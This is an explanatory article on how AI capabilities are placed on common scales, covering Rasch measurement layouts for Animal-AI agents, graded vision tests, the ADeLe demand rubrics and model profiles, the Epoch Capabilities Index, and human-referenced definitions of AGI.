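Multiplying success probabilities across demands changes what a level means. Under the Rasch model, an agent succeeds half the time when its capability equals the demand. An agent that exactly meets two demands therefore succeeds only a quarter of the time, and one that exactly meets seven succeeds less than 1% of the time. One way to avoid this is to use a soft minimum, where the weakest capability mostly determines the outcome.

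### Profiles of the Animal-AI Olympics entrants

Burden and colleagues applied this layout to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, a public competition, without knowing anything about how the entrants worked. They used 69 tasks in which the agent had to find and reach a reward. Visual capability runs from 0 to 1.9, in units of reward size, and navigation from 0 to 5.3, in units of distance. The last row of the table shows the starting assumption, before any results, that every level in the range is equally likely.

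| Entrant | Tasks passed | Navigation | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trrrrr | 99% | 4.79 ± 0.41 | 1.85 ± 0.08 |
| ocorcoll-AI | 39% | 1.65 ± 0.90 | 0.31 ± 0.27 |
| cocel | 36% | 0.25 ± 0.24 | 1.07 ± 0.51 |
| sparklemotion | 36% | 0.40 ± 0.38 | 0.59 ± 0.45 |
| No results yet | | 2.65 ± 1.53 | 0.95 ± 0.55 |

The entrants ocorcoll-AI and cocel passed almost the same share of tasks but have opposite profiles. Poor navigation seems to hold cocel back, but the results contain almost no information about how well it sees. The estimate of its vision in the last row, 1.07 ± 0.51, is hardly different from the starting assumption. Because navigation and vision are multiplied together, an agent that can hardly reach anything fails about as often whether it sees well or badly. The finding that ocorcoll-AI has poor vision is clearer.

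For sparklemotion, success did not fall steadily as rewards got smaller or further away, so the layout assigned it a fairly high noise level. Biases can also help explain an entrant's overall pass rate. Thursday had a higher navigation estimate than MadStorks (0.71 against 0.39) and similar vision, but passed only slightly more of the tasks (30% against 28%). Burden and colleagues attribute this to Thursday's stronger rightward bias, although the error on each of these estimates is large.

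Small errors at the top of the scale overstate how precisely ability was measured. The five best entrants all have a visual capability of 1.84 or 1.85, with an error of 0.08, but the layout doesn't allow values above 1.9 because no task had a small enough reward. An agent that could spot rewards half the size of the smallest one tested would get the same score. At the bottom of the scale, the entrant ice-play passed 4% of tasks and both its capabilities came out close to zero, so its makers can learn little from the scores about which one to fix first.

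To test the profiles, Burden and colleagues set aside a fifth of the tasks, estimated the profiles from the rest and predicted the missing results, repeating this 15 times. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of tasks, the profiles predicted results better than the agent's average score did. The other agents' results had less variation to explain. The formula may also fit the best agents badly. As printed, it gives an agent with little noise at most an 87% chance of passing any task, because S(1.9) is 0.87, but Trrrrr passed 99% of tasks. The software may rescale the gaps, since Burden and colleagues say linking functions can do this.

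### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the entrants' true capabilities, so Burden and colleagues also ran a blind test. One team invented 30 agents and simulated their results on 2,188 items from a battery about object permanence. A second team, which knew the battery but not the agents, had to work out each agent's capability profile from those results.

The battery relies heavily on control items. In its version of the cup task from the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a reward drops out of sight and the agent has to commit to one of several ramps. The task has 598 items, and 239 of them are controls in which the reward stays visible. An agent that also fails the controls probably has trouble with ramps or steering rather than with object permanence.

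The layout had seven capabilities: object permanence, memory, vision, and four kinds of movement (over flat ground, ramps, platforms and lava). It measured the demand on object permanence as the time the reward spends out of sight multiplied by the number of possible hiding places. When nothing hides the reward, that factor is set to 1, so it does not affect the product.

The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did best with agents that had object permanence and one specific weakness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error for object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents, and 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout. The gap shows how much accuracy depends on choosing the right features.

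Leaving a feature out of the layout can lead to a wrong diagnosis. One agent nearly always failed when the screen hiding the reward had a lot of green in its colour. Because the layout ignored colour, the team reported a slight weakness with lava instead. Another agent could do the cup task and little else. All the other tasks with hidden rewards had platforms in them, so the team attributed its failures to trouble with platforms as well as with object permanence.

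Two more agents cheated by always going to where they had last seen the reward. They passed 99% and 94% of items, and the layout gave them top scores for object permanence. Only 36 items, which come from an experiment on chicks, could have revealed the shortcut, and they were too few to outweigh the rest of the battery. In these items, the lights go out while the reward is rolling, and the reward changes direction in the dark. If a real system had learned the same shortcut, it would be just as hard to detect, and its makers would not already know its true abilities to check the scores against.

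### Graded vision tests for multimodal models

Most vision benchmarks for multimodal models still report percentages, which depend heavily on the choice of items. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reprints results from PerceptionBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol gets 62.4% of counting questions right. On the counting questions in *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the same model gets 10.7%, even though it needs only one correct answer in three attempts. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight models tested, scored 27.5% on counting and 65.6% overall. Su and colleagues kept only questions that people find easy, then removed those that models had mastered. This selection partly explains the low scores, which don't show the point at which models can no longer count reliably.

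Studies that control the number of objects come closer. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025), most of the models made errors of less than 10% with fewer than ten objects, and errors grew faster beyond 30. Busy textures increased errors at any number. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) found that mixing two or three kinds of shape also lowers accuracy. The survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) lists benchmarks that control occlusion, including one in which the model has to infer how a pattern of objects continues where they are hidden. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) investigates whether wrong counts arise in recognising the objects, representing how many there are, or putting the number into words.

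#### Clutter

Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, asked models whether a display of 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters contained a red T among red Ls and black Ts. At 32 letters, GPT-4o and o4-mini were right 50% and 54% of the time, which is chance level for a yes-or-no question. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right 98% of the time. The older models therefore have a threshold below 32 letters, but the test gives only a lower limit on the threshold of the newer ones.

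A crowded display might be hard because there is more to search or because small letters are hard to make out. Wick separated the two by keeping the crowded layouts and blurring the letters. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still found the target at every level of blur. GPT-5.5 used at least as many reasoning tokens (pieces of text it generates before answering) on sharp displays as on slightly blurred ones, so its extra work in crowded displays was mainly search. GPT-4o and o4-mini did not take the blurred test, so its results don't explain why they failed.

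#### Depth

Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether eleven open models could tell which of two objects is closer to the camera. Nearer objects usually look larger and sit lower in a picture. The researchers used computer-generated scenes so they could set size and height independently of true depth. When both cues pointed to the right answer, Qwen3-VL-8B was correct 94.4% of the time. When height pointed to the wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 42.8%, and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B's fell from 98.6% to 7.4%. Scores below 50% suggest bias, since a model that simply couldn't perceive depth would be right about half the time.

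They then trained a simple classifier to read the order of the objects from Qwen's internal representations. The classifier was right on 99.0% of the scenes in which height was misleading. Strengthening this signal inside the model raised Qwen's own accuracy on those scenes from 42.8% to 71.4%, which suggests that the information was present but had too little influence on its answers. The same intervention raised Gemma-4-12B's accuracy only from 34.0% to 37.6%, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

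#### A battery of visual factors

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*, adapted 20 visual subtests from a 1976 battery for people. In the latest version, which covers 39 models, GPT-5.5 has the best score at 55.9%, and university students average 78.8%. For 12 of the subtests, a program generates new items at three levels of difficulty by changing things like the size of a grid or the number of folds in a sheet of paper. These are GPT-5.5's scores:

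| Subtest | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember which number goes with which picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out where the holes are when folded, punched paper opens | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| Find a figure in a distracting background | 94% | 25% | 6% |
| Average of all 12 subtests | 74% | 60% | 50% |

The older GPT-4.1 averaged 29%, 23% and 22%, and scored higher on the hard version of some subtests than on an easier version. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a floor effect, because the items were too difficult for the gradient to appear. For GPT-5.5, even the hard version of the memory subtest is too easy to establish a level.

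The memory subtest also seems to measure how well models remember the names of things, more than how well they remember what pictures look like. Yuan and colleagues concluded this after testing three models from 2025, varying the number of pairs and the type of picture separately. With pictures of familiar things, GPT-4.1 scored 90% on 10 pairs and 93% on 80. With abstract patterns of lines, its score fell from 79% on 10 pairs to 33% on 80, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 74% to 10%. Clinical vision tests share this weakness. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) points out that many tests of the intermediate stages of vision use objects a subject can recognise and name, and adds tests aimed more directly at those stages.

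## How can thousands of benchmark questions be placed on common scales?

A law exam, a chemistry problem and a puzzle about dates share no physical quantity that a researcher could vary, as the items of a vision test do. To build a measurement layout, experts must work out what each item demands. This is feasible for arena tasks that vary in a few known ways, but not for thousands of unrelated questions.

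Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, or scoring guides, one for each kind of demand, and had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, apply all of them to 16,108 questions from 20 published benchmarks. They call the result ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". They then ran 15 language models on the questions and gave each model a capability level on every scale. The work appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026.

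### What the scales cover

The scales began as a list of 14 capabilities that Tolan and colleagues used in 2021 to compare AI benchmarks with human jobs. The list recorded only whether a task needed a capability, not how much of it. Zhou and colleagues kept seven broad capabilities that apply to text, split some of them to make 11, and added graded levels. They also added five fields of knowledge and two features that make questions harder without requiring more thought or knowledge.

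| Family | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive capabilities | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences (including medicine and law); everyday knowledge; formal sciences (such as mathematics); natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
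| Extraneous features | Atypicality; volume |

*Atypicality* is how unlikely a question is to have already appeared in books, tests or websites. A model may simply remember the answer to a question with low atypicality. *Volume* grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to answer the question. An exercise of ten simple sums that counts as correct only when all ten are right is harder than a single sum, but the arithmetic is no more advanced.

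A third extraneous feature, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, so it is 75% for a question with four options. It isn't one of the 18 scales because it describes the question's format, not something a system can have more or less of.

Zhou and colleagues treat two capabilities as distinct if many conceivable tasks would require a lot of one but not the other, even if the two usually go together. Factor analysis would merge capabilities that always rise and fall together in the models tested, and might have to separate them when new models are tested.

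The questions in ADeLe separate some scales better than others. Most correlations between demands are low or moderate, but two are above 0.8, and both involve learning and abstraction. A question that demands a lot of abstraction usually demands a lot of logic or critical thinking too. The 18 numbers in an ADeLe profile therefore contain fewer than 18 independent pieces of information.

### How a rubric anchors its levels

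Each rubric describes a demand in general terms, then describes levels 0 to 5+ and gives three examples of each. These are some of the examples for learning and abstraction, from the supplement by Zhou and colleagues:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 | Name Abraham Lincoln's father |
| 1 | Continue the sequence a, c, e, g |
| 2 | Work out what "brolly" means from "As it started raining, Alice opened her brolly" |
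| 3 | Work out from several sentences that the invented word "zork" probably means squirrel, and how to use it |
| 4 | While learning the board game Go after chess, discover how one group of stones can serve several purposes |
| 5+ | Design a new electronic instrument from the principles behind synthesizers, amplifiers and effect pedals |

Few people can name Lincoln's father, but the question rates 0 for abstraction because answering it only requires recalling a name. A knowledge scale should capture its difficulty instead.

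Zhou and colleagues based the levels on what share of people could answer a question, so that level 3 on one scale would be comparable with level 3 on another. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. They estimated from education statistics that about one person in 10 can answer a level-2 question, one in 100 a level-3 question and one in 1,000 a level-4 question, and used these proportions as a rule of thumb for every scale.

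The formal definition places a question at level 3 if a random sample of 1,000 people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly, but a random sample of 100 does not. Between 0.3% and 3% of people can therefore answer a level-3 question. (The paper defines the level as the highest number that meets the condition, but this must be an error for "lowest", because a larger sample would meet it too.)

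Some of the examples don't fit this rule. Far more than 3% of adults could work out what a zork is. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that the Sally–Anne test may be at level 4 for modelling other minds. In this test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the subject has to say where Sally will look for it. Most five-year-olds get this right, so it can't be a question that only one person in 1,000 can answer.

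Zhou and colleagues describe the rule as approximate and leave a proper calibration to future work. Until the scales are calibrated, comparing two models on the same scale is safer than comparing one model's levels on different scales. For example, a model at level 4 in natural sciences and level 3 in modelling other minds is not necessarily worse at understanding people than at science.

The scale has no fixed top, because "5+" means 5 or anything above it. Each further level would contain questions that about a tenth as many people can answer as at the level below. Researchers can add a level 6 or 7 without rescaling the lower levels.

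### From published benchmarks to rated questions

Zhou and colleagues took their benchmarks mainly from papers at six AI conferences in 2024. They wanted questions with objective answers that software could mark, and multiple-choice questions had to have at least four options. They took up to 500 questions from each of 63 tasks, for a total of 21,996.

Zhou and colleagues then removed about a quarter of these questions. GPT-4o flagged questions that seemed ambiguous or subjective, or whose answer key seemed wrong. Later, two models marked GPT-4o's answers, and the team dropped the questions on which the markers did not clearly agree. This cleaning probably removed some good questions that were merely hard to check. A researcher who looked at 50 questions flagged for a wrong key agreed with the flag for 32%, disagreed for 6% and could not tell for 62%.

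The battery's mix of questions reflects what benchmark makers had already published. According to item counts on the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, about a third of the questions come from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional subjects. Another fifth come from TimeBench, a collection of questions about dates and the order of events.

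GPT-4o rates each question on one rubric at a time, reasoning step by step before choosing a level. Rating every question on all 18 rubrics produces 289,944 ratings. Zhou and colleagues report that people usually needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one rubric, so rating the whole battery by hand would take roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five of the paper's authors, but GPT-4o is also one of the 15 models tested, so the method could be criticized as circular.

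### One question and one model, step by step

The supplement by Zhou and colleagues includes the ratings for a question about a 58-year-old man. We can follow this question through the procedure with Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, whose natural-science level was 4.3.

1. *Rate the question.* GPT-4o gives it 5 for applied sciences, 4 for natural sciences, 3 for logical reasoning, 3 for verbal comprehension and 3 for atypicality. The other 13 ratings are 2 or lower, and five of them are 0.
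2. *Build the benchmark's demand profile.* These ratings join those of the other questions from the same benchmark. The *demand profile* shows how many of the benchmark's questions fall at each level of each scale.
3. *Test the model.* Llama answers the question, and two language models compare its answer with the key and mark it as a success or a failure.
4. *Choose the scale on which the result counts.* The question's highest demand is for applied sciences, so the result counts at level 5 of that scale. It does not count towards Llama's level in natural sciences. If Llama failed, a lack of medical knowledge could be the cause even if its natural science were good enough.
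5. *Plot success against demand.* For natural sciences, 3,785 questions pass the same filter: 57 at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5. Llama's success rate at each level becomes a point on a graph.
6. *Fit a curve and read off the level.* The falling S-shaped curve through these points crosses 50% at a demand of 4.3.

In the fourth step, Zhou and colleagues limit the other demands by counting a question at a given level of a scale only if none of its other ratings is higher. Questions that make only one demand would be ideal, but they are rare. Nor can the researchers cover every combination of demands, since six levels on 18 scales allow more than 100 trillion.

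If a question's highest rating is tied across several scales, the answer counts on all of them. For example, a question about someone called Baron Todd rates 3 for attention, everyday knowledge and atypicality, and no higher on anything else. A model that fails it loses credit on all three scales, even if only one of these demands caused the failure. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how demands correlate in the battery, and that it works less well the more demands each question combines.

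### What exactly is the capability level?

The curve in the sixth step is the Rasch curve with an added slope, which works like an item's discrimination but belongs to the language model. The midpoint is the demand at which the curve crosses 50%, and the curve still has no term for guessing. In the fit, levels with at least 100 questions all have equal weight, so the 2,366 questions at level 4 don't outweigh the 663 at level 3. Zhou and colleagues also add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume every model fails, and give it half the total weight. Without this point, a model that succeeded equally often at every level tested would have a flat curve and no finite capability level.

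The published level is the area under the curve to the right of zero. Zhou and colleagues chose the area so that no model could have a negative level, because a negative level would make no sense on a scale that starts at "no demand". For most strong models, the area is almost equal to the midpoint. For example, a curve with a slope of 1 and a midpoint of 4.3 gives an area of 4.31.

For weak models with flat curves, the area under the curve can differ a lot from the midpoint. For example, a curve with a slope of 0.5 and a midpoint of 1 has an area of 1.95, but the model would pass only about 38% of questions at a demand of 1.95. A capability level is usually read as the demand at which the model succeeds half the time, so this reading is less reliable at the bottom of the scale.

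### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

Zhou and colleagues used the demand profiles and two criteria to check whether benchmarks measure what their makers say they do. A benchmark is *sensitive* to a capability if its questions demand at least level 2 on average and their levels vary widely, with a standard deviation of at least 1. It is *specific* if the average demand is below 2 on every scale it is not supposed to measure.

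None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both. Only five were sensitive to any of the capabilities that their makers said they measured, and six were not sensitive to anything. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | What its makers say it measures | What it is sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about when events happened | Everyday knowledge |
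| MedCalcBench | Medical knowledge, finding patient details, arithmetic | Attention and scanning |
| SAT | Critical thinking, problem-solving, analytical skills | Atypicality |
| OmniMath | Olympiad-level mathematical reasoning | Logical reasoning and abstraction, as intended; also attention and identifying relevant information |

A high score on TimeQA is weak evidence of skill at reasoning about time, because its questions vary mainly in how much everyday knowledge they need. GPT-4o answered 89% of them correctly.

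The sensitivity criterion can also mislead, because it rewards variation between questions. MedCalcBench's questions require a lot of applied-science knowledge, but that knowledge is missing from the benchmark's row, presumably because nearly all the questions require a similar amount. The benchmark can't rank models by medical knowledge if every question needs the same level, but a model without that knowledge would still fail. Zhou and colleagues say that MedCalcBench "actually measures" whether a model has enough attention to process the information, which understates the role of knowledge.

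### From "can models reason?" to "up to what level?"

Researchers have cited benchmark scores as evidence both for and against the claim that language models can reason. Zhou and colleagues explain the conflict by comparing the demands of the benchmarks on each side. Their main example is DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It has capability levels of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in abstraction. The table shows its scores on four benchmarks that people have used as tests of reasoning.

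| Benchmark | Typical reasoning demands | Main knowledge demands | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0 to 2 | Low | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy (olympiad mathematics) | About 3, some 4 | Formal sciences | 61.8% |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | About 3, a few 4 | Natural and applied sciences | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | About 4, a few 5 | Formal sciences | 13.3% |

The demand levels reconcile the first row, which could suggest that the model reasons well, with the last, which could suggest that it hardly reasons at all. The model handles elementary reasoning easily and struggles as demands approach its own level. A low score can also reflect demands other than reasoning. GPQA requires slightly less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but the model does slightly worse on it, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to GPQA's demands for scientific knowledge.

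Differences in reasoning demands also explain why papers have disagreed about whether models can reason. Papers from 2022 and 2023 that credited models with reasoning often relied on GSM8K or SVAMP, an elementary arithmetic benchmark with most demands around level 1. A 2025 paper that found models inadequate used proofs from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, where reasoning demands are mostly at levels 4 and 5. Both results are consistent with models having improved a great deal in between.

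The score of 13.3% is lower than this account predicts. A model with all three reasoning levels above 4 should pass more than half of the questions whose highest demand is 4. Some questions in OlymMATH Hard reach level 5, which may explain part of the gap. Each question also makes several high demands at once, which may lower the score further. If the model must meet each of the three reasoning demands separately at level 4, and its chance of meeting each one follows a Rasch curve, its chance of meeting all three is 62% × 57% × 55%, or about 20%. Level 4 may also cover too wide a range, with olympiad problems near the top.

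#### Long puzzles

In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues also reanalyse *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues. That paper tested models on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, and made the puzzles harder by adding discs or other pieces. Reasoning models did well up to a certain puzzle size and then failed, which many people took as evidence that they don't really reason.

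In the demand profiles, these puzzles vary little in reasoning level but widely in volume. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models failed mainly because the puzzles got longer. This shows that the test did not isolate reasoning, but the failure still matters because carrying out a simple procedure for hundreds of steps without error is useful. Whether that ability counts as reasoning depends partly on how the rubrics separate reasoning from volume.

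### The profiles of 15 models

Of the 15 models, six are from OpenAI, five are Meta's Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and four are small DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek models and OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini are *reasoning models*, trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering.

Zhou and colleagues give the share of all 16,108 questions that each model passed:

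| Model | Parameters | Reasoning model | Questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci-002 | 175 billion | No | 15.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | No | 21.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 11 billion | No | 46.3% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 90 billion | No | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 billion | No | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | Yes | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | Yes | 69.8% |
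| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | Yes | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o | Not published | No | 71.3% |
| o1 | Not published | Yes | 84.3% |

Llama-3.1-405B and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model passed almost the same share of the questions, though the Llama model is about 29 times as large. The capability profiles indicate that models like these reach similar averages in different ways.

#### Size

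Knowledge levels depend mostly on model size. Larger models know more in all five fields, and the small DeepSeek models are weaker on the knowledge scales than on the reasoning scales. But on nearly every scale, the largest models in the Llama and DeepSeek families improved little on the second-largest. Zhou and colleagues call this a clear case of diminishing returns, but the evidence is only one comparison in each family.

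#### Reasoning training

As expected, reasoning models have higher levels in logical and quantitative reasoning. They also do better at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds, and this holds even for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The result for modelling other minds is the more surprising of these two, but it is less certain because it is based on only about 300 questions.

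Training may not account for the reasoning models' whole advantage, because Zhou and colleagues let them write up to 16,384 tokens per answer and the other models only 2,000. They prompted the other models to think step by step, but some of these might have done better with a higher limit.

#### Distillation

The DeepSeek models were made by *distillation*, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. Distillation seems to pass on reasoning better than knowledge. It also worked poorly for spatial and physical reasoning, which Zhou and colleagues suggest may need both a chain of thought and a large model. However, the battery has few easy questions of this kind, and the curves fit worse on this scale than on the others.

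#### Following instructions

Davinci-002 passed fewer questions than a Llama model with less than a hundredth of its parameters. OpenAI released davinci-002 without training it to follow instructions, and it often repeats the question instead of answering. Its capability levels are therefore low on every scale, including knowledge, where its level may understate its actual knowledge.

### Newer models and a higher ceiling

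The 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested are now old. The version of o1 dates from December 2024, and the profiles give little information about the levels that models have reached by late 2026. In May 2026, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence still presented version 1.0 of the battery on its website and invited readers to submit results for other models, rate new benchmarks and extend the rubrics.

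Running a new model on the whole battery can be expensive, so Zhou and colleagues also made a 6,179-question version by removing most questions whose ratings closely matched those of many others. It gives nearly the same profiles for the 15 models as the whole battery does. *Scales++* (2025) also uses the ratings, except those for atypicality and volume, to choose smaller sets of questions.

A more serious problem is that the questions are too easy. GPT-4o passed more than 95% of the questions in five of the 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues say that the battery has very few good questions at level 5 or above, and that the best of their models still succeeded fairly often at level 5. Some of the published levels are therefore above 5, where the curve is extrapolated beyond the data. For a much stronger model, almost the entire curve would be extrapolated, and the model's level would depend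 heavily on the assumption that every model fails at level 20.

Adding harder questions would fix this and barely change the old results, because weak models' curves already predict that they would fail the new questions. But the human anchor can't extend indefinitely. Level 10 would require samples of 10 billion people, more than are alive, and the rule can't assign a level to a question that nobody has ever answered.

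## What else can define the levels of a general-ability scale?

ADeLe's levels depend on the share of people who can answer a question, so the scale has no further levels once nobody can. Researchers have also based a scale's unit on other AI models, the test results of a sample of people, or the time a skilled person needs for a task.

### A population of models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each language model one number for general capability. The research group Epoch AI computes it solely from a table of benchmark scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The method uses no human test takers and no ratings of what each question demands. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced it using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of that table was empty because most models had scores on only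 some of the benchmarks.

They fill the gaps with the item response formula, treating each whole benchmark as one item. A benchmark has a difficulty in place of a demand level and a slope in place of a discrimination. The software looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce every score in the table. To see how this connects models that took different tests, take an invented table in which all the slopes are 1:

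| | Easy benchmark | Middle benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 73% | 27% | Not tested |
| New model | Not tested | 73% | 50% |

A score of 73% puts a model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty, and 27% puts it one unit below. The old model is therefore one unit above the easy benchmark and one unit below the middle one, so the middle benchmark is two units harder than the easy one. The new model is level with the hard benchmark and one unit above the middle one, which puts it two units above the old model.

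If we place the easy benchmark at 0 on the scale, the old model is at 1 and the new one at 3. The formula then predicts the missing scores, which are 12% for the old model on the hard benchmark and 95% for the new model on the easy one. We can place both models on the same scale only because they both took the middle benchmark.

The scale's zero point is arbitrary, as in any item response model. The unit is arbitrary too, because multiplying every capability and difficulty by ten and dividing every slope by ten would not change the model's predictions. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an easy, older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-5's estimated capability is 2.65.

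The public index uses two models as fixed points, much as Celsius originally used the freezing and boiling points of water. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that these two models have no margin of error, and that the margins for all other models show the uncertainty in their position relative to these two.

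#### What an ECI score means

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training had improved by 6 points a year. Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1, but both had 90% intervals from about 159 to nearly 165, so their index scores did not show which was more capable. The best score has since reached 173.

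An ECI score like 173 means little until it is converted back into benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives the example of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.21 and 0.08. A model at 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. At 173, the formula gives over 99% and 90%. The index has no maximum, but a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, so one that scored above 90% on every benchmark would have no ECI score until harder benchmarks were built.

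Those harder benchmarks are difficult to place at first, because when nearly every model scores close to zero, it is clear that a benchmark is hard but not how hard it is. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

A model's score can also change even if the model stays the same. In the September table, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150 and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model from 2023, scored 107. Epoch AI's later profiles, *Claude Opus 4.5* and *Phi-2*, put them at 152 and 97. The software fits all the data jointly, so results for other models can change an old score. Burden and colleagues raised this objection to estimating difficulty from a group of AI systems. Other changes to the data or method may also have contributed. Both new scores are within the old 90% intervals, but Phi-2's interval was wide, from 88 to 113.

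The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's capabilities, which Ho and colleagues accept is false. Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall level predicted. Several of them scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models scored higher. A highly specialised model can be excellent in its own field and still get a low ECI score.

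According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index also uses each model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. The same model may perform worse on a cheaper setting.

#### Averaging the scores instead

A simpler kind of index combines benchmark scores without estimating difficulty. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the Intelligence Index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, as a composite of ten tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66 on 1 September, the highest so far, and GPT-6 Astra matched it eight days later.

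Averages are comparable only if every model takes the same benchmarks. In the invented table, the old model averages 50% on its two benchmarks and the new model averages 62% on its two. The formula predicts that if both had taken all three, they would have averaged 37% and 73%, a gap three times as large.

An average has the advantage that testing a new model doesn't change old scores, though adding a test does. A model that averages 66 on ten equally weighted tests would drop to 60 if the makers added an eleventh on which it scored zero.

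### A sample of people

Both kinds of index compare models only with benchmarks and with one another. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing models with people. Its framework, developed at Google DeepMind, is meant to show how far AI systems are from artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning the full range of human cognitive capabilities.

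It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

For each faculty, researchers would give an AI system a varied set of private tasks. An outside party would audit the tasks and the results. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The system's level on a faculty would be the percentage of these people it outperforms.

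ADeLe's levels also refer to shares of the population, but those shares are estimates based on education statistics. Burnell and colleagues propose measuring them instead. Their paper profiles three hypothetical systems and reports that benchmarks have large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

#### What a percentile means

A percentile is a rank, so equal gains in score can raise it by unequal amounts. If scores follow a bell curve, a system that improves from the average to one standard deviation above it rises from the 50th percentile to the 84th. The next standard deviation adds only 14 percentile points, and the one after that adds 2. Once a system outperforms everyone in the sample, further improvement doesn't change its percentile.

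Easy tasks cause the opposite problem. Suppose 95% of people get every item right on a 50-item reading test. A system that misses one item outperforms at most 5% of people, although it reads almost as well as most of them.

Burnell and colleagues single out systems that score above the human median on all ten faculties. This standard is stricter than matching a typical person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median on all ten. Even if every pair correlated at 0.5, about one in 11 would.

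The result also depends on which tools people and AI systems may use. A system with internet access can look up historical facts, so a test meant to measure its memory may measure its ability to search instead. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate systems together with their built-in tools, so they recommend giving people the same tools and deciding for each test which tools to allow.

#### The AGI score

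*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a checklist, whereas Burnell and colleagues use a sample. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". Its ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists derived mainly from a century of factor analyses of people's test scores.

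Each domain is worth 10% and is divided into narrower abilities. General knowledge, for example, gives 2% each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks but not a fixed set of questions, so assessors can use the best tests available at the time. They scored two models:

| Domain (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
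| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
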